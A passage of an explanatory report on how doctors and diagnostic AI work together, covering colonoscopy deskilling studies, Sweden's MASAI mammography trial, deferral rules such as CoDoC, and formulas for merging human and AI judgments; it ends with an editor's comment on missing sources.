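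The same commitment can make a doctor hold on to a wrong answer. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and asking doctors for a first answer leads them to reject 30 more of its 100 wrong answers. If they also reject another 2% of its right answers, they get 18 of those cases wrong, for a net gain of 12 correct cases. At 4%, they get 36 wrong, for a net loss of 6.

The evidence on the size of that loss is mixed. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions clearly improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. In the trial that adapted GPT-4 for joint diagnosis, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored at least as well as those who answered first. But the readers in Tschandl and colleagues' skin experiment always answered first, and the AI's probabilities still raised their accuracy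 by 13 points. Late advice can evidently change a doctor's mind when the doctor is unsure and the display shows how strongly the AI disagrees.

Asking doctors for a first answer also takes time on every case, including the large majority in which the AI is right. This hardly matters for a photograph that takes six seconds to judge, but for a written case that takes several minutes, it could use up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. A hospital could save time by asking for a first answer only in a random sample of cases, or only when the AI's confidence is low. The second rule, however, would leave doctors unprepared for the errors the AI makes when its confidence is high.

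## Colonoscopy: learning to use an AI and losing skill to it

Experiments like those with skin photographs test doctors on a short series of cases, so they can't show how doctors change after months of working with an AI. Colonoscopy studies can show this because some clinics have used polyp-detecting software since 2021 or earlier.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while looking for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. AI software analyses the video live and draws a box round anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor looks at the spot and decides what to do. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* compares the software to a "second observer".

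This observer can look only where the doctor points the camera. If the doctor withdraws too fast or doesn't check behind a fold, the polyp there never appears on the screen and gets no box. So there is no score for the AI alone. Even a test on recorded videos would depend on how well a doctor had steered. Studies of this software can test augmentation but not complementarity. (Related software that judges whether a polyp is harmless can work without a doctor's opinion, and some studies used it that way, according to *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*.)

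The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate counts all patients, including those without adenomas, so it is not a sensitivity and can fall either because doctors miss more adenomas or because fewer patients have them.

### Gains in trials and in everyday practice

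*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises a 2024 analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues, which pooled 44 randomised trials. The software raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. In trials where doctors examined the same patient twice in a row, it cut the share of adenomas missed the first time from 35.3% to 16.1%. The gain in detection varies by product. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* reports a relative increase of 26% for ENDO-AID and 15% for GI Genius.

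Results are weaker in settings closer to ordinary work. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* and *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* report randomised trials with experienced doctors, and neither found a significant gain. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* found a small gain in about 17,600 colonoscopies, mostly from detecting tiny adenomas.

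| Adenoma detection rate | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 44 pooled trials | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada | 37.7% | 38.4% |
| Trial in five private practices | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| Observational data, about 17,600 colonoscopies | 27.3% | 29.5% |

The two everyday trials had 497 and 914 patients, too few to rule out a gain of seven points. HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* reports that in a larger trial, of 3,213 people with a positive stool test, the software made no difference to the detection of adenomas or of advanced growths. Hassan, Maselli, Repici and colleagues (2024) pooled non-randomised studies in *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia* and also found no improvement, though they rated the certainty of that evidence as very low.

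One possible reason for the difference is that doctors in a trial know when the software is on. They may feel some pressure to show that it works, as the researchers suggest in a passage quoted by MDedge, and inspect the bowel more carefully when using it. Expert bodies have disagreed about whether to recommend the software. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against it because the evidence on cancer itself was so uncertain (*Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*), while a panel for the medical journal *The BMJ* recommended against it, according to The Hospitalist.

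### A fall in detection when the AI was off

All these comparisons assume that a doctor working without the AI today is as good as one who has never used it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption at four Polish centres that introduced ENDO-AID in late 2021. The centres were in a trial in which the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived.

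The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Without the AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The size of the drop surprised the researchers, and two of them said it "points to a genuine change in behavior", as The Hospitalist reported. They suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it.

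If so, some trials have exaggerated the software's benefit. The AI appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% if we count only the Polish colonoscopies done after it arrived, but both figures are below the 28.4% that the same doctors had achieved before.

### Fewer adenomas found, or fewer to find

The low rate on days with the AI also gives reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole drop. In trials, ENDO-AID raised detection by about a fifth to a quarter. Doctors using it here reached 25.3%. If the patients had stayed the same, the doctors should have reached about 34% or more, even if they had become worse at working without the AI.

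The doctors' skill may instead have stayed the same, with the rate without the AI falling to 22.4% because the later patients had fewer adenomas. If the AI raised that rate by a fifth, the rate with the AI would be about 27%, which is close to what happened. The same figures could also result if the doctors had become careless on all days, and the study doesn't show which explanation is correct.

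The patients may have changed between the two periods, because Poland suspended its national screening colonoscopy programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the drop almost unchanged. However, the adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether doctors were hurrying.

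Chance may have contributed too. The two centres with the highest rates before they had the AI also had the largest falls (from 39.7% to 27.6% at one), and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a return towards the average. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy didn't change.

The period was also short for a loss of skill. On average, each doctor did 39 of the study's AI-assisted colonoscopies, which seems too few to make someone with decades of experience forget what a polyp looks like. A lapse of attention is more plausible, and the Polish researchers cite some support for it. In one experiment, mammography readers detected less when they expected AI support. In another, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. A lapse of attention could harm patients as much as deskilling, but it might end as soon as doctors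 stopped expecting help.

By December 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori were calling the study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it. In one of those letters, which has the same title as the study (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skill. If software reliably spots polyps, a doctor might spend less effort scanning the picture and more on bringing every part of the bowel into view.

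### Later evidence from Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on a Norwegian study that found no lasting loss of skill, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used GI Genius, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

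| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI, but showed no clear benefit after it was removed. Their rate looks higher in the last phase mainly because the three doctors who started with the lowest rates did few of that phase's colonoscopies. After the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, almost no difference remained. For the experienced doctors, the interval for the change from first phase to last runs from a drop of about five points to a small rise, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. A loss limited to tiny polyps could also fail to show up in this measure.

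Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using the AI, which would reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using it on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study led by Okumura, makes this explanation less convincing. One hospital put the software in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years, so its doctors, like those in Poland, went on working both with and without the AI. Detection did not decline in the 2,356 colonoscopies without AI that the researchers analysed. Doctors who already had high detection rates even seem to have improved. But doctors can get better for many reasons in three years, and such improvement might have hidden some loss of skill.

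Together these results make a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors less likely than the Polish study alone suggested. They are weaker evidence about people who learn colonoscopy with the AI on from the start and may never develop the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that such training improved later performance, but it looked back at the records of only six doctors.

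### Whether doctors learn when to trust an AI

Long use might also help doctors learn which of an AI's answers to doubt. The Polish and Norwegian studies can't show whether it does, because they counted what doctors found and not how often doctors dismissed a correct box or acted on a false one.

The skin-diagnosis experiment by Groh and colleagues comes closer, since the doctors got feedback after every image and learned something about how good the AI was overall. But the comparison of the stronger and weaker AI doesn't show whether the doctors also got better at picking out the AI's wrong suggestions.

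Without feedback, doctors can fail to notice even a large change. Some of the British film readers did not notice when the mammography software missed most of the cancers in their new cases.

Teaching doctors about an AI's particular weaknesses might work better than leaving them to discover these or giving them a general course on AI. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov call for training on serrated polyps, which are easy to overlook. The Polish researchers cite a 2023 paper by Kunar and Watson on telling people that detection software is fallible, and think that nudges might help doctors use AI more critically. To test this directly, researchers could teach some doctors which errors a particular AI tends to make, then compare them with untaught doctors on new cases containing such errors. None of the colonoscopy studies above did this.

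### Why experience teaches slowly

Colonoscopy gives doctors quick feedback about false alarms. When the software draws a box around a fold or a bubble, the doctor can usually see the mistake right away. Some of the Norwegian doctors found the alert sound disturbing, and false boxes can be tiring.

When the software misses a polyp, however, the doctor learns of the error right away only if they see the polyp themselves. If they overlook it too, nobody finds out unless a later examination reveals it or the patient develops cancer years afterwards. Doctors therefore learn mainly about the misses they would have caught by themselves, and hardly at all about the ones that harm patients. They could easily conclude that the software is annoying but doesn't miss much.

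Even with perfect feedback, a doctor would need many cases. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no answers and is right 95% of the time. The number of verified cases needed to estimate its accuracy *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For an accuracy of 95% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456 cases. To check whether the AI is equally accurate for men and women, both under and over 60, a doctor needs 456 cases in each of the four groups, or 1,824 in total.

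Those 456 cases would contain only about 23 errors. If the doctor had corrected nine of them, the doctor's true rate of correction could be from about 20% to 60%. But the doctor would need to know this rate to judge whether overriding the AI helps.

In the Polish study, each doctor did about 39 colonoscopies with the AI in three months. At that pace, a doctor would need nearly three years to reach 456, and the software may have changed by then. The Norwegian study used version 2 of GI Genius. A new version can correct old errors and introduce others, so some of what the doctor has learned no longer applies. If only one case in ten is checked, the doctor needs ten times as many cases. The checked cases are also unlikely to be typical, because doctors order further tests mainly when they already suspect something.

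A group of hospitals can learn where an AI fails much faster than one doctor can. The four Polish centres together did 456 colonoscopies with the AI in about two months. If the centres checked a random sample of cases and told all their doctors where the AI had failed, each doctor could learn from errors they would rarely see on their own.

### What lost skill does to the pair

A doctor who has lost skill repairs fewer of the AI's wrong answers. If an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor spoils 5% of its right answers and repairs 60% of its wrong ones, the pair gets 915 cases right (855 + 60), more than the AI alone. If the doctor's skill then declines and the repairs fall to 30%, the pair gets 885 right (855 + 30), while the AI alone still gets 900.

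A doctor who loses skill may also defer more to the AI, which can hide the loss. If the doctor now overturns only 2% of the AI's right answers, the pair gets 912 cases right, almost as many as before. The loss becomes visible when the AI gets worse, perhaps because the hospital buys a new scanner. If the AI is right in only 800 cases, the pair would get 880 right with the original doctor and 844 with the deskilled one.

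In colonoscopy, the effect depends on which skill declines. Write *v* for the share of adenomas that the doctor brings into view, *u* for the share of those that the doctor would recognise unaided, and *m* for the share of those in view that the software marks. If the doctor accepts every correct box, and unmarked adenomas are no harder to recognise than the rest, then

share found without the software = *v* × *u*

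share found with the software = *v* × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *u*]

The table uses invented values, with software that marks 90% of the adenomas in view.

| Doctor | *v* | *u* | Found without software, of 1,000 | Found with software, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original skill | 90% | 80% | 720 | 882 |
| Recognises fewer adenomas | 90% | 60% | 540 | 864 |
| Inspects the bowel less thoroughly | 80% | 80% | 640 | 784 |
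| Recognises fewer but inspects more thoroughly | 95% | 60% | 570 | 912 |

The software makes up for most of a loss in recognition but not for poor steering. The last row shows the reallocation that van de Sande and colleagues have in mind. Patients do better than before when the software is on, and much worse when it is off.

They recommend that hospitals measure doctors' results with and without the AI separately, which would reveal a change like this. They also recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. The letter doesn't test whether such practice works, and the Polish study gives some reason for doubt. Doctors in that study did 47% of their colonoscopies without the AI after it was introduced, so if they did lose skill, frequent practice without the AI didn't prevent it.

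## Dividing cases between doctor and AI instead of sharing them

Even with better displays and more practice, doctors must still weigh the AI's advice on every case. A hospital could avoid this with a deferral rule, set in advance, that sends each case to either the AI or a doctor. Alternatively, the doctor and the AI could answer separately, and a fixed formula could combine their answers.

### What a deferral rule can gain

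Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no answers on 1,000 cases. It is confident about 700 and gets 98% of those right. It is uncertain about the other 300 and gets 70% of those right, for a total of 896 right answers (686 + 210). If doctors are right on 80% of the uncertain cases, a hospital that gives them those cases and leaves the rest to the AI gets 926 right (686 + 240).

The hospital might also want doctors to check the cases where the AI is confident. Suppose they wrongly change 5% of the AI's right answers in those cases and correct half of its wrong ones. They would lose about 34 right answers and gain 7, and this net loss would cancel nearly all the benefit of the rule.

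| Who decides | 700 confident cases | 300 uncertain cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 686 | 210 | 896 |
| AI on confident cases, doctors on uncertain ones | 686 | 240 | 926 |
| Doctors on uncertain cases, and checking the confident ones | 659 | 240 | 899 |

These doctors are ten times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one, but to improve on the AI's confident answers they would have to be more than 49 times as likely. On the uncertain cases, they do better than the AI if they are right more than 70% of the time. Doctors who are less accurate than the AI overall can therefore still improve accuracy a lot, provided the rule assigns them the cases where they are more accurate than the AI.

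### The MASAI trial

Sweden's MASAI trial is the main test in everyday practice of using an AI's score to divide medical work. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a program that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

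In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram and also saw the AI's advice, so the trial did not use a pure deferral rule. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023). For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images once without the AI's marks and then again with them. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

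The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping that the resulting bias would help. A radiologist who knows cancer is likely should look harder and recall women more readily, while one who knows it is very unlikely should raise fewer false alarms. The scores were very informative. In an analysis of the first 80,000 women, screening found cancer in 72 of every 1,000 with a score of 10, compared with 0.2 of every 1,000 with scores of 1 to 7.

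The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The number of cancers found at screening comes from Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations*, and the number of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

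| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with the AI, without more false alarms, and did 44% less reading. Among the first 80,000 women, they did 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the group without AI. Lång and colleagues estimate that the difference would take one radiologist 4.6 months at 50 mammograms an hour.

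The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%. The top of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, so the result meets their standard for being no worse.

Radiologists using the AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light in that time. Finding them early could save lives if they would have become dangerous later, but some might never have caused harm. In the earlier analysis, the AI group had 60 cancers confined to the milk ducts or lobules, compared with 38 in the other group. The older detection software raised the same concern about overdiagnosis.

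### What MASAI leaves untested

Removing the second reader from most mammograms saves work, but it can't by itself find more cancers. Radiologists probably found the extra cancers because they saw the AI's scores and marks, or because they had more time for the riskiest images. MASAI is therefore good evidence for its whole procedure, but it doesn't show that dividing cases works better than having the AI advise doctors.

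Unlike the radiologists in Fenton's study, those in MASAI did not raise more false alarms. This may be because Transpara showed them fewer marks than the older software did. The researchers set it to show marks only for the roughly 30% of mammograms with the highest scores. The MASAI radiologists were also mostly experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read a mammogram alone.

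The trial had no AI-alone arm, so it can't show whether radiologists using the AI were more or less accurate than the AI alone, or whether the AI could safely clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7 in the earlier analysis, radiologists recalled 259 and found six cancers. Clearing these women automatically would have missed up to six of the 244 cancers found in the AI group and avoided 253 false alarms. But some recalls were for symptoms the women reported, which the AI had no information about.

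### Learning a rule from past cases

In MASAI, the cut-off between one reader and two was fixed before the trial began. A hospital could instead learn from its own records when its doctors do better than its AI. DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* describes CoDoC, an early system for doing this, which researchers at DeepMind and Google Research published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

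CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the AI's confidence that disease was present, the clinician's reading of the image, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. It uses them to estimate how accurate the AI and the clinicians are, relative to each other, at each level of that confidence. For a new patient, it uses the AI's confidence to choose between accepting the AI's decision and sending the case to a clinician. It doesn't need the images or access to the AI's inner workings.

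On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than common clinical workflows, without missing any cancers that those workflows would have found. In simulations that let the AI decide some cases alone, clinicians had to read only a third as many. These results were calculated from readings that clinicians had already made, so they don't show how clinicians would behave if they knew the AI had handled the easy cases. Clinicians might then become more suspicious or more tired.

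DeepMind's page also reports that a few hundred past cases are usually enough to train the system. In ordinary breast screening, 300 women would include only one or two with cancer, far too few to learn which cancers an AI misses. A hospital would therefore have to choose a set of cases with a much higher share of cancers, then adjust for that higher share.

### Measuring where people beat the AI

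A rule based on past readings can't show what would happen if the people who get the uncertain cases also saw the AI's prediction. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) offers a way to find out without testing every possible arrangement.

Their method needs an AI whose probabilities are calibrated, so that among all the statements it rates 80% likely to be true, 80% are true. Call this probability *x*. Answering "true" when *x* is above one half and "false" when it is below, the AI alone is right with probability

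max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

The researchers then estimate *V*(*x*), the probability that a person who sees *x* makes the right decision. The AI should decide every case where *V*(*x*) is lower than max(*x*, 1 − *x*), and people should decide the rest.

Economists call *V* a sufficient statistic because finding the best arrangement requires no other information about the people. People may distrust the AI, overrate themselves or stop trying when its prediction seems certain, but how often they are right already reflects all of this. The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how it is worded or which other cases are left to the AI.

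*V* also shows whether to hide some of the AI's information. Suppose the AI gives one statement a 40% chance of being true and another 60%. The software could show people each figure, or show only the average, 50%, for both statements. Showing each figure is better if the average of *V*(0.4) and *V*(0.6) is higher than *V*(0.5). When the same holds for every pair of values, *V* is convex, and people should see the exact prediction for every case they decide.

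The researchers tested the method on fact-checking, with members of the American public instead of doctors. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements from a database based on Wikipedia. They could search the web and see a prediction from GPT-4o, which had no web access. People were more accurate than the AI when its prediction was between 33% and 69%. When the prediction was 50%, which is no better than a guess, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI.

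In the second stage, a new group of people tried several arrangements. The time in the table is an average over all statements, including those the AI decided, which count as zero time.

| Arrangement | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide after seeing every prediction | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
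| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its prediction | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest after seeing its prediction | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI was more accurate than using the AI alone, so the people contributed something. Also showing them the AI's predictions added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Those predictions were close to 50%, so they gave people little information. Seeing uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate in the chest X-ray experiment, but here it seems to have had little effect either way.

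Unlike the radiologists, the people in the fact-checking experiment gave the AI's prediction roughly its proper weight but relied far too heavily on their own opinion. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs trust the advice but misjudge their own abilities. If so, training that helps one group could be useless for the other.

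### How far fact-checking resembles diagnosis

The method's main assumption is more doubtful in medicine. When people judged statements without help, their opinions were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones). A radiologist and an AI look at the same X-ray, so their opinions overlap much more. The radiologist's accuracy could then depend on why the AI is uncertain as well as on how uncertain it is. The method could still work, but researchers would have to test it with doctors.

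The fact-checking experiment also counts every error equally. A hospital would have to replace *V* with a measure that gives a missed cancer more weight than a false alarm. The method allows this, and it could greatly change the range of cases that go to doctors.

Because *V* describes people and not a particular AI, the researchers could also estimate results for a newer AI, using predictions from GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, with web access. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The researchers estimated that people who saw its predictions and made every decision themselves would be right on 83.0%. The best division would give people 13.9% of the statements and reach 86.7%, barely better than the model alone.

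This calculation involved no new participants, and people might defer more to a model they knew to be better. The database also contains errors. Of the 20 supposed mistakes by the newer model that the researchers checked, 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous label. Still, the estimate shows how a deferral rule can keep giving people cases when they add almost nothing. In most of those cases, the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right.

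### Merging separate answers

A deferral rule uses only the doctor's or the AI's opinion on each case, while a merging formula uses both but requires a doctor to read every case. If the doctor answers without seeing the AI's prediction, neither opinion can influence the other.

The simplest formulas use only the doctor's and the AI's yes-or-no answers. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes two. "Diagnostic alertness" counts the patient as ill if either the doctor or the AI finds disease, and "diagnostic skepticism" only if both do. The table gives an invented example in which the doctor and the AI make mistakes independently of each other.

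| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 80% | 95% |
| AI | 85% | 90% |
| Ill if either finds disease | 97% | 85.5% |
| Ill if both find disease | 68% | 99.5% |

Each formula improves one measure and worsens the other. A screening programme can reduce this trade-off by using the "either" rule only to choose cases for a closer look. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD did this with mammograms, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even when neither reader had flagged it. This procedure worked better than the conventional one.

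Formulas can work better when they use probabilities. In the skin experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, combining the AI's probabilities with the pooled answers of many readers was more accurate than using either alone. Individual readers who saw the probabilities did not achieve this complementarity.

The fact-checking results are less encouraging for merging. A fitted formula that combined each person's stated probability with the AI's was right on 75.3% of statements, compared with 74.9% when the statements were divided between them. When the AI was confident, the person's opinion hardly ever improved on its prediction, and when the AI was uncertain, its prediction hardly improved on the person's.

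### Why the errors have to differ

As with advice, merging answers or dividing cases can help only if the doctor and the AI make different mistakes. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and a doctor on 800. A rule for settling their disagreements can correct only those of the AI's 100 errors that the doctor doesn't also make.

| AI errors the doctor shares | Disagreements | Doctor right in | Share a rule must settle correctly to match the AI | Total right if it settles 75% correctly |
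|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 260 | 80 | 69% | 915 |
| 60 | 180 | 40 | 78% | 895 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 875 |

In the first row, the doctor and the AI agree on 740 cases and are both right on 720 of them. A rule that settles 75% of the 260 disagreements correctly adds 195 correct answers, for a total of 915. In the second row, the doctor is just as accurate and the rule just as good, but the result is worse than the AI alone. In the last row, the doctor never corrects the AI, so always following the AI is the best possible rule.

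Even in the first row, the AI is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, so a rule based only on overall accuracy would always choose the AI's answer. To benefit from the fact that the doctor and the AI make different errors, the rule must also use information that varies from case to case, such as how confident each of them is.

### No rule is safe everywhere

Settling disagreements by following whichever opinion is more confident can fail badly, even when the doctor's and the AI's probabilities are both perfectly calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved this in what they call a "no free lunch" theorem. The invented example below has 140 patients.

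| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of disease | AI's probability of disease | More confident opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Healthy | 40% | 80% | AI, wrong |
| 6 | Ill | 20% | 60% | Doctor, wrong |
| 10 | Ill | 40% | 40% | Both wrong |
| 4 | Healthy | 60% | 60% | Both wrong |
| 15 | Healthy | 0% | 40% | Both right |
| 24 | Healthy | 20% | 0% | Both right |
| 60 | Ill | 100% | 80% | Both right |
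| 6 | Ill | 60% | 100% | Both right |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. For instance, the doctor gives 25 patients a 40% chance of disease, and ten of them are ill. The AI gives 75 patients an 80% chance, and 60 of them are ill. If any chance above 50% counts as a diagnosis of disease, the doctor is right about 120 patients and the AI about 111. Following the more confident opinion for each patient gets only 105 right, because whenever the two disagree, the less confident opinion happens to be correct.

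The theorem applies to any fixed rule that turns two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision. Unless the rule in effect always follows the same party, it will do worse than the less accurate of the two in some situations. The table shows why. If a rule sometimes follows the AI and sometimes the doctor, we can imagine a group of patients for whom it always follows the wrong one, then add patients on whom the doctor and the AI agree until both are calibrated again.

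The theorem doesn't mean that merging usually fails, since real patients aren't chosen to make the rule fail. But measuring accuracy and calibration separately for the doctor and the AI can't guarantee that a rule will help. Campagner and colleagues take the theorem to mean that a rule has to use details of the case, not just each party's overall accuracy. A hospital needs records of how often the doctor and the AI are right on the same patients.

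The threshold that Guo and colleagues propose for error correlation is simplest when the doctor and the AI are right with the same probability *a*, only slightly above one half. They argue that a rule based on answers and confidence can then beat both only if

error correlation < *a*

Their more general formula is not useful at the accuracies that matter in medicine. For an AI that is right 90% of the time and a doctor who is right 80% of the time, it gives a correlation limit of 3.1, which rules nothing out because no correlation can be higher than 1. Yet when the doctor shares all 100 of the AI's errors, as in the last row of the earlier table, the correlation is only about 0.67 and no rule can beat the AI.

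Neither formula implies Guo and colleagues' plain-language summary, that near-perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors. Their predictions matched results from people and AI systems sorting everyday photographs, a task very different from diagnosis. The result also covers only rules that combine finished answers, whereas a doctor and a chatbot discussing a case might reach a diagnosis that neither had suggested.

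### When the AI's confidence misleads

How well a deferral rule works depends on the score used to divide the cases, and some scores contain little information. In the fact-checking study, GPT-4o's accuracy depended on how the researchers obtained its probabilities. It was right 73.3% of the time when they calculated the probabilities from the likelihood it gave to the words "true" and "false", but only 67.5% of the time when they asked it to state a probability. The second figure is hardly better than the roughly 66% it would have scored by calling every statement true. If a hospital asks a chatbot how sure it is, the answer may be useless for dividing cases.

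Scores can also be least informative about the cases that most need a second opinion. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% to 90% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. A rule like MASAI's would have sent the other 55% to a single reader. Many interval cancers can't be seen on the earlier mammogram, so even a perfect AI would not catch them all. But *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that upgrading a model from version 1.7 to 2.1 raised the share of screening cancers with the top score from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers stayed at about 45%, so the upgrade helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

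An AI can also be confidently wrong about patients or equipment unlike those it learned from. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which radiology systems performed 6% worse on average on data from elsewhere than on familiar data, with changes ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% drop.

In the 1,000-case example, suppose a new scanner lowers the AI's accuracy on its 700 "confident" cases from 98% to 85% without lowering its confidence. The deferral rule now yields 835 correct answers. If doctors had kept checking the confident cases, changing 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones and correcting half of its wrong ones, the total would have been about 858. Checking by these doctors raises the total once the AI's accuracy on its confident cases falls below about 91%.

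With a strict deferral rule, nobody looks at those cases, so the hospital might not notice the change. It could check a random 5% of them, which is 35 of every 1,000 cases overall. If the AI were 98% accurate, the hospital would expect to find fewer than one error in those 35, and if it were 85% accurate, about five. The rule also needs a fallback for cases the AI can't process. In the first analysis of MASAI's AI group, Transpara failed to score 306 of about 40,000 mammograms, which then received the standard reading.

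A deferral rule based on an image also divides the cases before anyone has considered other information about the patient. In MASAI, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were for symptoms they had reported, such as a lump. The AI's score was not based on these reports. A hospital could send every woman who reports a lump to a doctor, whatever her score, but it is harder to write a rule for facts that matter only in combination or come up only when a doctor asks. Merging avoids part of this problem, because the doctor can use the patient's history before giving an answer, but it loses the time that deferral saves doctors.

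<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: two studies in the brief are missing because none of the pages supplied covers them: the Max Planck study of merged human and AI diagnoses, and the Lancet Digital Health study in which physician input improved models' answers. Both belong under "Merging separate answers". The pages describe the theorem of Peng, Garg and Kleinberg only secondhand, through Campagner and colleagues. The fuller statement of it here comes from general knowledge and should be checked against the original paper. The 140-patient example is the author's own. -->

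## How general the pattern is, and the argument for AI without a physician

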